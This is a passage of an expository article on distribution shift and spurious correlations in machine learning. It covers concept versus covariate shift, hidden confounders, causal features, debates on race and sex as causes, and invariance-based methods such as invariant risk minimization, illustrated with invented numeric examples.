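# Spurious correlations and the robustness of learned models when features change meaning across domains

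## How a feature can change its meaning from one domain to another

In machine learning, a predictive model is a rule that uses known facts about a case to guess an unknown one. The known facts are called features, and each is one input variable, such as a person's age, a word in a message or the background of a photograph. The unknown fact is the target. Developers train the model by fitting it to past cases for which they have both the features and the target. They then deploy it, meaning they use it on new cases for which they have only the features. For example, a bank trains a model on loans that customers have already repaid or defaulted on, then applies it to new applicants.

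A model works well if the new cases resemble the ones it was trained on. But new cases often come from another hospital, another state, a later year or a different population. Each of these settings, with its own distribution of data, is a domain. A model trained in one domain can fail in another for two different reasons, which we can distinguish with a little notation.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

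Write X for the features, Y for the target, and P(X, Y) for the probability of each combination of the two. This joint probability always splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

P(X) describes the mix of inputs, such as the share of a hospital's patients who are over 70. P(Y | X) is the probability of the target Y given those inputs. Under covariate shift, P(X) differs between two domains while P(Y | X) stays the same. Under concept shift, P(Y | X) differs, whether or not P(X) does.

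In an invented example, a labour office in state A wants to predict which adults are unemployed. One feature in its records is "has public insurance", meaning that the government pays for the person's health cover. Of 1,000 people with public insurance in state A, 600 are unemployed. The office's model therefore predicts "unemployed" for anyone with public insurance and is right for 60% of them. State B adopts the model, but only 300 of 1,000 people with public insurance there are unemployed, so the same prediction is right for 30% of them, and the opposite prediction would have been right for 70%.

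P(unemployed | public insurance) is 0.6 in state A and 0.3 in state B. The feature changes its meaning between the states because the same value supports a different conclusion in each, which is called concept shift. If state B instead had 5,000 people with public insurance, 3,000 of them unemployed, the mix of inputs would differ from state A's, but predicting that people with public insurance are unemployed would still be right 60% of the time.

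Covariate shift can be harmful. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) points out that training on a finite sample favours simple rules that fit well where the training data are dense, and most cases in the new domain may lie elsewhere. Even then, the old data still contain a true relation that a better model could capture, whereas under concept shift the relation itself has changed.

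Terminology varies between authors. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses "X-shift" and "Y|X-shift" for the two cases. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines concept shift as a change in P(Y | X), but also uses the term for the arrival of new classes, as when a model for telling dogs from cats is shown a fox. The arrival of new classes is a different problem, and "concept shift" does not include it here.

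The image dataset Colored MNIST is a very pure case of changed meaning. Experimenters coloured each handwritten digit red or green so that colour correlated strongly with the label in the training data, then reversed the correlation in the test data. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses the dataset to illustrate correlation shift, in which both domains contain the same feature values but the link between those values and the label differs. In diversity shift, by contrast, the new domain contains feature values that the old one lacked. A check for unfamiliar inputs would not catch the reversal in Colored MNIST, because the model has already seen red and green digits in training.

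### Three sources of changed meaning

The two unemployment rates in the insurance example do not reveal their own cause. At least three different situations could produce them.

A feature's meaning may change because two domains record it differently. For example, people with public insurance might have a 60% unemployment rate in both states, but state B's software fills every empty insurance field with "public". State B has 400 people with public insurance, of whom 240 are unemployed. The software adds 600 people whose field was empty, most of whom are insured through an employer, and only 60 of the 600 are unemployed. The file therefore lists 1,000 people with public insurance, of whom 300, or 30%, are unemployed. A change of units can also alter what a value means. A blood glucose reading of 7 is mildly high in millimoles per litre but close to fatal in milligrams per decilitre.

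Hospitals face this problem whenever diagnosis coding changes. According to *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers*, the coronavirus pandemic brought new codes into ICD-10, the international list of diagnosis codes, and models trained on earlier codes performed worse from 2020 onwards. Both the frequency of the codes and the relations between them had changed. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* compares intensive-care records from before and after 2014, the year it gives for the move from ICD-9 to ICD-10, and finds that the typical data patterns of both survivors and non-survivors changed over time. Neither case isolates the effect of the codes, because much else in medicine changed over the same years, most obviously during the pandemic.

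Alternatively, both states may record insurance in the same way but differ in something neither records. Suppose the main employer has closed in some districts. People there are more likely to be unemployed, and more likely to have public insurance because they have lost an employer's health plan. The closure is a hidden confounder, a variable that influences both a feature and the target but is missing from the data. Suppose also that, in both states, 40% of adults in the closure districts have public insurance, compared with 10% elsewhere, and that 70% of adults with public insurance in the closure districts are unemployed, compared with 20% elsewhere.

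State A has 2,000 adults in closure districts and 2,000 elsewhere. Its 1,000 publicly insured adults are thus 800 from closure districts and 200 from other places, of whom 560 + 40 = 600 are unemployed. State B has 500 adults in closure districts and 8,000 elsewhere. Its 1,000 are 200 and 800, of whom 140 + 160 = 300 are unemployed. With U for the hidden variable, the general formula is

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, U) · P(U | X), summed over the values of U,

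which gives 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6 in state A and 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.3 in state B. Everything that depends on the type of district is the same in both states. Only the number of people in each type of district differs, and that is enough to halve the rate.

*Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (2024) formalizes this situation by assuming that the distribution of an unobserved variable U differs between two domains, while the distribution of every other variable given U stays the same. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) adds that when U influences both features and target, one change in U can cause covariate shift and concept shift together. This happens in the invented states too, where the share of adults with public insurance drops from 25% to about 12%.

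Whether a change counts as covariate shift or concept shift therefore depends on which columns the file has. If both offices recorded the type of district, P(Y | X, U) would be identical in the two states and only covariate shift would remain. Wang and colleagues tried something similar on real data. They trained models on US census records from California to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year, and tested them in Puerto Rico. Accuracy fell substantially, mostly because of concept shift. The relation between features and income differed most for college-educated people in jobs such as management, business and education. Wang and colleagues suspected language was the reason, because such jobs depend on communication and Puerto Rico is mainly Spanish-speaking. When they added a column for English proficiency from the census database, the loss from concept shift shrank considerably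 and all 22 of the algorithms they compared did better in Puerto Rico. This is good evidence that a missing variable was at least part of the cause, but the same column brought no significant improvement when models trained in California were tested in South Dakota.

The unrecorded difference can also be a local practice. If job centres in state A enrol every newly jobless client in public insurance, and job centres in state B leave it to the client, enrolment will follow unemployment more closely in state A, even though the dataset has no column for job centres. In medicine, a diagnosis that used to predict early death may stop doing so once an effective drug arrives. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, recommends that dataset documentation describe known changes in medical practice, such as a new laboratory test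 or treatment.

Finally, the social or legal rule behind the feature may differ. Suppose state A grants public insurance only to people with almost no income, while state B also grants it to low-paid workers. Of state B's 1,000 publicly insured people, 400 would have qualified in state A, and 240 of these are unemployed. The other 600 qualify only under the wider rule, and 60 of them are between jobs. That again makes 300 unemployed people in total. These numbers are the same as in the case of the empty fields, and the two data files could match row for row. Cleaning the file would fix the empty fields, but it would not help here, because all 1,000 people really do have public insurance and the states differ in who qualifies for it.

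Real rules of this kind are common in public benefits. Reddy and colleagues give the example of a model that uses household attributes to predict who receives food stamps. Each US state has its own eligibility rules. In this example the rule determines the target rather than a feature, but P(Y | X) changes either way. A legislature can also change a rule within one state, which makes last year and this year different domains.

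### Causal features, anti-causal features and confounders

How vulnerable a feature is to these changes depends partly on its causal relationship to the target. A causal feature influences the target. *Initial Results for Pairwise Causal Discovery Using Quantitative Information Flow* (2022) uses the standard medical example of predicting lung cancer from the number of cigarettes a person smokes. An anti-causal feature is one that the target influences. Brain shrinkage on a scan is an anti-causal feature for Alzheimer's disease, because the disease causes the shrinkage.

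Age can be a hidden confounder in the same task. Older people have more brain shrinkage and a higher risk of Alzheimer's, so if an archive of scans omits age, an unrecorded variable influences both the feature and the target. *Causal machine learning for healthcare and precision medicine* warns that a classifier relying on shrinkage alone may do worse on younger adults who have the disease and on older adults who are cognitively normal. This warning is based on causal reasoning, not a measured result. A given amount of shrinkage is stronger evidence of disease at 55 than at 85, so a clinic with young patients should interpret it differently from a clinic with old ones.

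Schölkopf and colleagues explain why the direction of causation matters. They assume that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect is independent of how common the various values of the cause are. If X causes Y, then P(Y | X) is that mechanism, and a change in P(X) gives no reason to expect a change in P(Y | X). If Y causes X, the stable mechanism is P(X | Y), and the model needs the reverse quantity, which Bayes' rule supplies:

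P(Y | X) = P(X | Y) · P(Y) / P(X)

The probability of a label given a feature changes whenever P(Y) changes. Suppose a symptom appears in 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy people everywhere. In a specialist clinic where 500 of 1,000 patients are sick, 450 sick and 50 healthy patients have the symptom, so 90% of patients with the symptom are sick. In a general practice where 100 of 1,000 patients are sick, 90 sick and 90 healthy patients have it, so only half of those with the symptom are sick.

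The insurance feature is partly anti-causal in this way, because losing a job can put a person on public insurance. Suppose 60% of unemployed adults and about 4.4% of working adults have public insurance in both states. If the unemployment rate is 10% in state A and about 3% in state B, then about 60% of publicly insured adults are unemployed in A and 30% in B, even if both states have the same law and record insurance the same way. The difference comes from whatever made jobs scarcer in state A. This case belongs with the unrecorded changes, but the unrecorded variable need not be a confounder, since it may influence insurance only through employment.

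The stability of causal features also rests on assumptions. Schölkopf and colleagues assume there are no hidden confounders, and they argue that the independence of mechanism and input is plausible for mechanisms of nature. Their example is genetic splicing, whose basic machinery may be much the same across species even though the sequences differ. Legislators, by contrast, write an eligibility rule with a particular population in mind and may rewrite it when that population changes, so it is not a mechanism of nature.

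### Why data from the training domain cannot reveal the problem

Before lending its model to anyone, a careful office in state A would test it, usually on records set aside during training. The test would show that the insurance prediction is right about 60% of the time. A million more records from state A would make that figure more precise but bring it no closer to 30%. State A's records are equally compatible with a rate of 30%, 60% or 90% in state B, because they contain no information about state B's software defaults, plant closures or laws.

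Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* that the source data may contain little information about the target domain, and that generalising to a completely new and unknown domain is impossible. They expect concept shift to be common in tables of records, because such tables leave out relevant variables, and less common in images, because people label the same picture in much the same way wherever it comes from. How often it actually occurs has to be measured across real domains.

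Pooling several domains does not automatically help either. Reddy and colleagues simulated domains that differ in the average level of a hidden confounder. The target rose with the feature within every domain, but a linear regression on the pooled data had a negative slope. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, arose because the domains with higher values of the feature had lower values of the target, due to factors missing from the data.

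Information from state B does help. It need not be statistical, since the software manual or the eligibility law might settle the matter quickly. Failing that, even a small sample with known outcomes can be informative. Among 32 publicly insured people, we would expect about 19 to be unemployed at state A's rate and about 10 at state B's. If state A's rate held in state B, a random sample of 32 would contain 10 or fewer unemployed people only about once in a thousand times. Zeng and colleagues used samples of this size to adjust their models to new US states. On the task of predicting public insurance coverage, 32 labelled cases from the new state produced modest gains in performance, averaging 1.2 percentage points over 2,550 pairs of states and 5.4 points in the worst 500 pairs.

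### A first sense of "spurious correlation"

People often describe a feature that misleads in a new domain as spuriously correlated with the target. In the statistical sense, a correlation between two variables is spurious when it arises by coincidence or from an outside variable, not because one influences the other. Schölkopf and colleagues mention the old example of storks and births. The number of storks may help predict the human birth rate, but bringing in more storks would not raise it.

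*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a medical example. Image models for recognising pneumonia relied on metal tokens visible in chest X-rays from different hospitals instead of on signs of disease in the lungs. A token can identify the hospital, and hospitals differ in how many of their patients have pneumonia, so the token predicts the disease without being a sign of it. At a new hospital with different tokens, the prediction has no basis.

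Public insurance fits this description less well. Under state A's strict rule, people qualify for public insurance because they have almost no income, often because they are unemployed, so the correlation with unemployment is neither a coincidence nor the result of an outside variable. The feature still misleads in state B. Whether the correlation counts as spurious depends on which of several conflicting criteria a researcher uses.

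## When a correlation counts as spurious, and when it is socially charged

Machine-learning researchers use "spurious" for more than correlations produced by chance or an outside variable. For example, many call the link between the word "not" and contradictions between sentences spurious, even though "not" often creates the contradiction.

### Four grounds for calling a correlation spurious

For a scoping review, researchers read 65 machine-learning papers published between 2019 and 2024 and noted how each explained what was wrong with a correlation. They identified four grounds: relevance, generalisability, human-likeness and harmfulness. After discussing each paper, they assigned it one or more of these grounds or recorded that it lacked a definition. The review shows how researchers justify their work in print, which may differ from how they choose problems in practice.

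Researchers who appeal to relevance want a model to use only features that belong to the task. In Waterbirds, a set of test images of land birds and water birds, the background is assumed to have no bearing on the kind of bird shown. But relevance depends on the list of permitted labels. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a picture of a person holding a tench is labelled "tench". The person is irrelevant only because ImageNet's 1,000 classes include neither "angler" nor "person".

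By the criterion of generalisability, a correlation is spurious if it fails on new data. It is hard to say which new data should count. Every correlation fails in some conceivable domain, so requiring correlations to hold everywhere would make them all spurious. An image classifier that still works in another city may not work on another continent, and researchers rarely specify how broadly they expect it to generalise.

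Critics also object when a model uses cues that no person would use. For example, image classifiers often recognise an animal by the texture of its fur, whereas people rely more on its shape. Applying this standard requires knowing how people see, but most psychological research has drawn its participants from rich Western societies, and some findings on visual perception differ substantially elsewhere. The standard is also poorly suited to medical imaging, where developers often want a model to outperform doctors.

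Some correlations cause harm when a model learns them. Messages that mention minority groups are more often abusive, because those groups are often targeted online. A moderation model that learns this link may delete harmless messages containing the words "gay" or "lesbian". Some researchers object to any use of a protected attribute, even one that does little harm. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, women make up 95% of the people with blond hair, and researchers call the link between hair colour and gender spurious even though it is unlikely to hurt anyone.

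A feature can be spurious on one of these grounds and acceptable on another. The link between minority groups and abuse may hold on every platform and still be harmful to use. Public insurance predicted unemployment in state A but not in state B, so it fails on generalisability. But it is relevant to employment, and a human clerk in state A would probably use it too.

### Features a model should ignore and features it needs

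*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) shows that researchers use the word "spurious" for features that call for opposite treatment. Some are irrelevant to the label, such as the director's name in a film review. "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" is still positive if we delete "Spielberg". Others are necessary for the label but not sufficient, such as negation words in natural language inference, where a model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time". If the word "not" were hidden, nobody could tell which label is right.

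Joshi and colleagues define the difference with two probabilities:

- Probability of necessity: among cases that have both the feature and the label, the probability that the label would change if we replaced the feature.
- Probability of sufficiency: among cases that have neither, the probability that adding the feature would produce the label.

"Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?" averages a feature's probability of necessity and probability of sufficiency over the contexts in which the feature occurs. The film title "Titanic" scores about zero on both in most reviews, although it matters in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic". The paper defines a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency. Taken strictly, this makes nearly every word spurious, since context can reverse the effect of almost any word, so the paper suggests treating a feature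 as non-spurious in practice if its sufficiency is high. Negation words have low sufficiency and high necessity, so a model needs them but should not rely on them alone.

To estimate these probabilities, someone has to alter the examples and judge the results. One example is lexical overlap, the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". If we change "actor" to "teacher" in the hypothesis, the entailment disappears, as it does with most other substitutions that are not synonyms. High overlap is therefore often necessary for entailment, but many pairs with high overlap are not entailments.

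Joshi and colleagues tested what happens when a model loses a necessary feature. They trained a language model, RoBERTa-large, on a standard collection of inference examples, then repeatedly erased from its internal representation whatever a simple classifier could use to detect lexical overlap. After about 300 rounds, most of the information about overlap was gone, and accuracy fell sharply on the worst-affected group, pairs with high overlap but no entailment. When they did the same with an irrelevant feature, a "!!" that they had added to some hypotheses, accuracy hardly changed. They attribute the difference to the way a model combines necessary features with others. For example, it has to combine "not" with "good" to understand "not good", so erasing every trace of "not" also destroys the combination.

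Balancing the training data so that the feature no longer predicts the label is a gentler approach, but it does not make the model's performance independent of a necessary feature. A model trained only on balanced high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially entailments, which often require different knowledge, such as that northern Canada is cold. When the balanced feature was "!!", the model performed similarly whether or not the test examples contained it.

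An artificial punctuation mark and a natural property of sentence pairs differ in more than necessity, which weakens the comparison. Joshi and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment on sequences of ten numbers. In one task, the label depended on whether the first two numbers matched. In the other, the presence of a 2 reversed the answer. In the first task, where a 2 was irrelevant, it became harder to detect in the model's representation as its correlation with the label weakened, while in the second, where it was necessary, it stayed easy to detect even with no correlation. This supports the claim that models retain necessary features, but it does not measure how much removing them hurts performance.

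Necessary features also complicate testing. RoBERTa-large correctly classified 93.6% of the high-overlap pairs without entailment in the standard collection, but only 56.2% of those in HANS, a set of examples designed to expose reliance on overlap. HANS contains constructions that are rare in the training data, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", so a low score may reflect unfamiliar grammar as well as reliance on overlap.

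### Correlation without influence, and influence without correlation

Under a stricter proposal, every correlation between a single word and a label in a language task is spurious, because context can always change what the word contributes. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) tests this idea on a toy model of restaurant reviews. Each sentence has a subject such as "the pizza", a linking phrase such as "was" or "was not", and an adjective such as "delicious" or "greasy". The sentiment depends only on the linking phrase and the adjective.

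Suppose reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi. Eisenstein describes the strength of this preference with a number α between −1 and 1. Positive pizza reviews and negative sushi reviews each have probability (1 + α)/4, while negative pizza reviews and positive sushi reviews each have probability (1 − α)/4. If α is 0.6, these probabilities are 40% and 10%, so 80% of pizza reviews are positive. Yet changing "pizza" to "sushi" in a sentence doesn't change its sentiment, a property known as counterfactual invariance. In a town where α is −0.6, only 20% of pizza reviews are positive, so a model that learned to predict positive sentiment from the word "pizza" will fail there.

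A word can also affect sentiment without correlating with it. An invented dataset of 400 reviews might contain 100 each of "was delicious", "was not greasy", "was greasy" and "was not delicious". Half of the 200 reviews containing "not" are positive, and so are half of the 200 containing "delicious". Neither word correlates with sentiment, but deleting "not" reverses the sentiment of every review that contains it.

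Words in real text are very rarely balanced perfectly across labels, so almost every word will correlate with some label. Eisenstein concludes that picking out the dangerous correlations requires knowledge of the subject. For example, we know that some reviewers dislike pizza, but we can hardly imagine a reviewer using "amazing" as a criticism. Topic frequencies also vary between domains much more than word meanings do. Eisenstein acknowledges that knowing what influences the label is not always enough. In the toy model, "not" and "delicious" both influence sentiment, so the causal test gives no reason to worry about one more than the other.

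The causal test also depends on which way causation runs. Eisenstein treats the text as the cause of the label but notes that a writer may have the label in mind first. In medicine the direction is often clearer. An infection causes a cough, and suppressing the cough does not cure the infection. A test based only on influence on the target would therefore class the cough as irrelevant, even though it is useful evidence of the infection.

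### Whether race or sex can be a cause

Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" is easy, but whether a similar change to a person's race or sex makes sense is disputed, and the answer matters in law. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act forbids employers from taking certain actions "because of" sex. In 2020 the Supreme Court described the test for this as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) cites the ruling as evidence that the legal concept of discrimination is causal.

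*Race causation and underdetermination* sets out the dispute as three claims that cannot all be true: all causes are manipulable, race is a cause, and race is not manipulable.

Holland (2003), in *Causation and Race*, denies that race is a cause in an important sense of the word. *Causes*, an online summary of the manipulation view, quotes his rule that causes are "experiences that units undergo and not attributes that they possess". A drug's effect on a patient is the difference between what happens to that patient with the drug and without it. Likewise, the effect of race would be the difference between what happens to a person and what would have happened to the same person with another race. If race is essential to who someone is, that second outcome does not exist. A regression coefficient labelled "effect of race" then describes a difference between groups, not the result of a possible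 intervention. Holland still considers race useful in causal studies because it can show whether an intervention, such as a training course, works differently for different groups.

The computer scientist Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, instead denies that causes must be manipulable. He counts a variable as a cause if other variables respond to it, as height and hormone levels respond to sex. His main example is obesity, whose effect on mortality critics had called undefined because diet and exercise both reduce weight but have different side effects. Pearl replies that P(death | do(obesity = x)) refers to a hypothetical minimal intervention that sets obesity to x and leaves everything else alone. We cannot change the pressure in a tyre without changing the volume, temperature or amount of gas, but we still say that tyre pressure affects how bumpy a ride is.

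Pearl also argues that such effects are worth knowing because they can be more stable than the effects of policies. Smoking's effect on cancer is biological and should carry over from one culture to another, whereas the effect of banning cigarette advertising depends on how people respond to advertisements. This is a good reason not to limit science to what we can manipulate, but race may not allow a minimal intervention that leaves everything else alone.

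Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that sex does not allow one either. They discuss a case from the 1970s in which the University of California, Berkeley, accepted 44% of male applicants to graduate school but only 35% of female applicants. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose one department admits 60% of its applicants and another admits 20%, regardless of sex. If 600 of 1,000 men apply to the easier department and the rest to the other, 360 + 80 = 440 men get in. If only 375 of 1,000 women apply to the easier department and the rest to the other, 225 + 125 = 350 women get in.

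In Pearl's diagram of the case, sex influences admission both directly and through the choice of department, and the direct effect represents intentional discrimination. The calculation changes the applicant's sex while holding the department constant. In the invented example, this makes no difference to admission. But the calculation assumes modularity, meaning that we can change one link in the diagram while the others stay as they are.

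Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. They compare sex to Catholicism, which would not be the same thing without belief in the resurrection, so that belief is part of being Catholic rather than an effect of it. An individual Catholic may skip Mass, but if all Catholics attended Saturday services at a temple instead, the word "Catholic" would no longer mean what it does now. Similarly, they argue, part of what sex means in our society is that people associate mathematics with men and that more men apply to study it.

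Their best argument compares sex with earlobe shape. An admissions officer who rejects people for having attached earlobes is irrational and perhaps cruel, but does not commit the special wrong of sex discrimination, because earlobes have no social significance. If society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and treated them as unsuited to it, rejecting them would be that kind of wrong. So the social patterns that a causal model holds constant are the ones that make acting on sex objectionable. We may therefore be unable to determine whether admissions in our world are discriminatory by calculating what would happen if men and women applied to the same departments.

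This argument does not show which patterns belong to the meaning of sex or when acting on them is wrong. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say a moral theory would still have to settle the second question. Other philosophers resist the choice between these positions. *On Interpreting Causal Effects of Race* argues that race is manipulable on many views that treat it as socially constructed, because we can coherently ask what would have happened to someone had their race been different, without assuming anything about biology. *Causal agnosticism about race* recommends withholding judgement on whether race is a cause, because race often violates the conditions for inferring causation.

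In *Race as a Cause*, Woodward (2026) agrees that claims about race as a cause are often unclear and violate modularity, but defends causal analysis of the specific mechanisms that produce racial disadvantage. This is probably the most useful position for judging a model in a new domain, because researchers can check whether a given practice, such as steering some applicants away from certain departments, exists there too. The dispute also affects how to interpret experiments that change the name on a job application. As Weinberger notes in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, these experiments manipulate a signal of race, not race itself.

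### Unstable and objectionable correlations

A feature is socially meaningful if it marks a social category, or if people read it that way, so that its link to outcomes runs partly through how people and institutions respond to it. A correlation between such a feature and a target is socially charged if people contest its use on ethical or legal grounds. Whether the correlation holds in other domains is a separate matter, so there are four combinations:

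| | Not socially charged | Socially charged |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable across domains** | The word "amazing" and a positive review | Being a woman and working as a nurse |
| **Unstable across domains** | The word "pizza" and a positive review | Being a man and gaining admission to Berkeley, where the overall gap vanishes within departments |

Most nurses in the world are women. An image generator that responds to requests for "a nurse" almost entirely with images of women reproduces this fact, but people who accept the fact may still object that the images reinforce a stereotype. Their objection concerns whether the generator should show the world as it is or as it could be, so data from more countries would not resolve it.

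At Berkeley, too, evidence that the correlation is unstable does not settle the moral question. A model trained on the pooled records, with sex as its only feature, would rate men's chances higher in every department. The departmental figures show that this would be a mistake, but not that the admissions process treated women fairly. Someone who accepts these figures can still object that society steers women towards departments with fewer places per applicant.

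Researchers have to measure P(Y | X) in at least two domains to show that a correlation is unstable. To show that using it is objectionable, they have to identify what the model is for, whom its errors harm, and which legal or moral rule its use would break. A law that forbade the labour offices in states A and B to judge people by their insurance status would still apply if insurance predicted unemployment equally well in both states.

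## What theory guarantees for models built on causal features

A developer with no data from the new domain can still choose which features the model uses. One proposal is to use only the causes of the target, because the mechanism by which they produce the target may stay the same even where other correlations change. Statisticians have proved a version of this claim, but its usefulness depends on how realistic its assumptions are.

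### The invariance claim and its assumptions

Suppose that a target Y depends on its direct causes and on random noise e that is independent of them:

Y = h(causes, e)

P(Y | causes) depends only on h and the distribution of e. It therefore stays the same as in training if a new domain leaves both unchanged, no matter how it changes the features. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, calls the proof trivial and traces the idea to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943.

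A stronger claim concerns prediction error. Let f_θ be a model with parameters θ, and let the loss ℓ measure how far its prediction is from the truth, for example by the squared difference. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, give the result in this form:

θ_causal = argmin_θ sup_{Q ∈ 𝒬} E_Q[ℓ(Y, f_θ(X))]

Here 𝒬 is the set of all domains that could arise if someone set the features to arbitrary values without changing the equation for Y. For each model, "sup" gives the highest average loss in any of these domains, and "argmin" picks the model that minimizes it, called the minimax optimal model. By the theorem, this is the model that uses the true causal relation.

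The claim requires the features to include every direct cause of the target. An unrecorded cause does no harm if it is unrelated to the recorded ones and equally common in every domain, because it is then part of the noise. The plant closures in the invented states A and B don't meet the second condition, since they affected a much larger share of adults in state A.

The target's mechanism must also be the same in the new domain. If state B counted people on training courses as employed and state A did not, two people in identical circumstances could be unemployed in state A and employed in state B. A model trained in state A would misclassify the person in state B even if it used only causes.

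A third requirement is that developers know how the causes affect the outcome at the values they will take in the new domain. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the training domains together cover every possible value of the causal factors. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) instead assumes a linear relation, which lets a model extrapolate beyond the data.

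Finally, 𝒬 contains arbitrarily large changes to the features. The causal model's guarantee also covers small changes, but if all realistic changes are small, another model may be a better choice. Biologists sometimes face drastic changes. Bühlmann describes the task of predicting when a thale cress plant will flower after one of its genes is switched off, using measurements of 21,326 genes in unaltered plants. Switching off a gene is an extreme change to one feature and probably leaves the rest of the flowering mechanism intact.

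Developers can check whether a relation holds across their training domains, but they can only assume that it will hold in a new one. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, but they believe that nobody can say anything substantial about an unseen domain without an assumption of this type.

### What worst-case safety costs

A small example shows how much accuracy a developer may give up. Let X1 be a worker's exposure to dust, Y the severity of a lung disease and X2 a score for coughing, all measured relative to the average:

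X1 ~ N(0, 1)
Y = X1 + e
X2 = aY + n

The noise terms e and n are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The number a describes how strongly coughing reflects the disease, and only a differs between domains. In the training hospital, a = 1. It might fall to 0 in a hospital where every patient takes a strong cough suppressant. In a hospital that records the score on a reversed scale, a = −1.

The causal predictor uses only exposure and predicts that Y equals X1. Its error is e, so its mean squared error is 1 in every hospital.

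The full predictor also uses coughing. In the training hospital, X1 and X2 each differ from Y by noise of variance 1, and the two noise terms are independent. The best guess is therefore their average, (X1 + X2)/2. In a hospital with a different a, this guess is off by

Y − (X1 + X2)/2 = X1·(1 − a)/2 + e·(1 − a/2) − n/2

The three terms on the right are independent, so their variances add up to the mean squared error:

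(1 − a)²/4 + (1 − a/2)² + 1/4

| a in the new hospital | Error of X1 alone | Error of (X1 + X2)/2 | Lowest possible error there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The full predictor does worse than the causal one only if *a* is below about 0.38 or above about 2.62. Between these values, leaving out the cough score makes predictions less accurate, and in the training hospital it doubles the error.

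The causal predictor is still minimax optimal. When a = 0, the cough score is pure noise, and no predictor can have an error below 1. Every predictor's worst error across all values of a is therefore at least 1, and the causal predictor's is exactly 1. But the causal predictor is not the best predictor in every hospital. When a = −1, a model trained on local data would learn that a low score means severe disease and would have an error of only 0.5.

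The full predictor's average performance depends on how much a varies across new hospitals. If a has mean 1 and standard deviation s, the average error is (1 + s²)/2. This exceeds 1 only if s is greater than 1, in which case the cough score would be useless or misleading at many hospitals. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove a similar result for models trained on several domains. When the coefficients vary around zero, a model that uses only invariant features is at least as good on average as one trained on the pooled data with all features. When they vary around another value, this guarantee holds only if the variation is large enough.

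Nastl and Hardt found that models using all features did better than models using only causal features on each of 16 real tasks. In their simulations, causal features gave the best accuracy in a new domain only after a strong shift. Because of the results on real tasks, they doubt that the theorem's assumptions hold in ordinary tabular data, though they do not dispute the theorem itself.

Causes are not always the best features to keep under a severe shift. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025), Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim construct an example in which a classifier that uses all ten causes of the target is wrong 20% of the time in every domain. Adding an unstable feature reduces the error to 1% and 4% in the two training domains but raises it to 49% in the new one. A classifier that uses only a single effect of the target is wrong just 3% to 5% of the time in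 all three domains, because the effect is nearly a copy of the target and the mechanism that produces it does not change. According to *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021), even the full set of stable features is not always the minimax choice, and a subset of them may be safer.

### Learning invariant features from several domains

Developers rarely know which features are causes, but with data from several domains they can look for features whose relation to the target stays the same. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) test whether the target's distribution given each subset of features is the same in all training domains. They then select only the features that appear in every subset that passes. If the method's assumptions hold, the probability of selecting any feature that is not a direct cause is at most a level chosen by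 the user, such as 5%.

The method can be so conservative that it selects no features. Suppose the dust data come from two hospitals, one with a = 1 and one with a = 0. The subset {X1} passes, and both subsets that contain X2 fail. The empty subset also passes, because disease severity has the same distribution in both hospitals, so no feature appears in every passing subset. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues instead choose the passing subset with the lowest prediction error, which is {X1} in this example. Their choice may include features that are not causes, because their goal is prediction rather than causal discovery.

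Neither approach suits photographs, where a single pixel has no stable meaning. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore learn a representation Φ, a set of numbers computed from the raw input, along with a final classifier w that turns those numbers into a prediction. Writing R_d for the average error in training domain d, the method solves this problem:

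minimise Σ_d R_d(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, where w must minimise R_d(w∘Φ) in every training domain d

In principle, we could take each candidate representation and find the best final classifier for each training domain separately. If the best classifier differs between domains, something in the representation changes meaning between them, so we reject that representation. Among the representations for which one classifier is best in every domain, we choose the one with the lowest total error.

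Searching in this way is impractical for a neural network. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes the final classifier at w = 1, so that Φ itself is the prediction, and adds a penalty for each domain:

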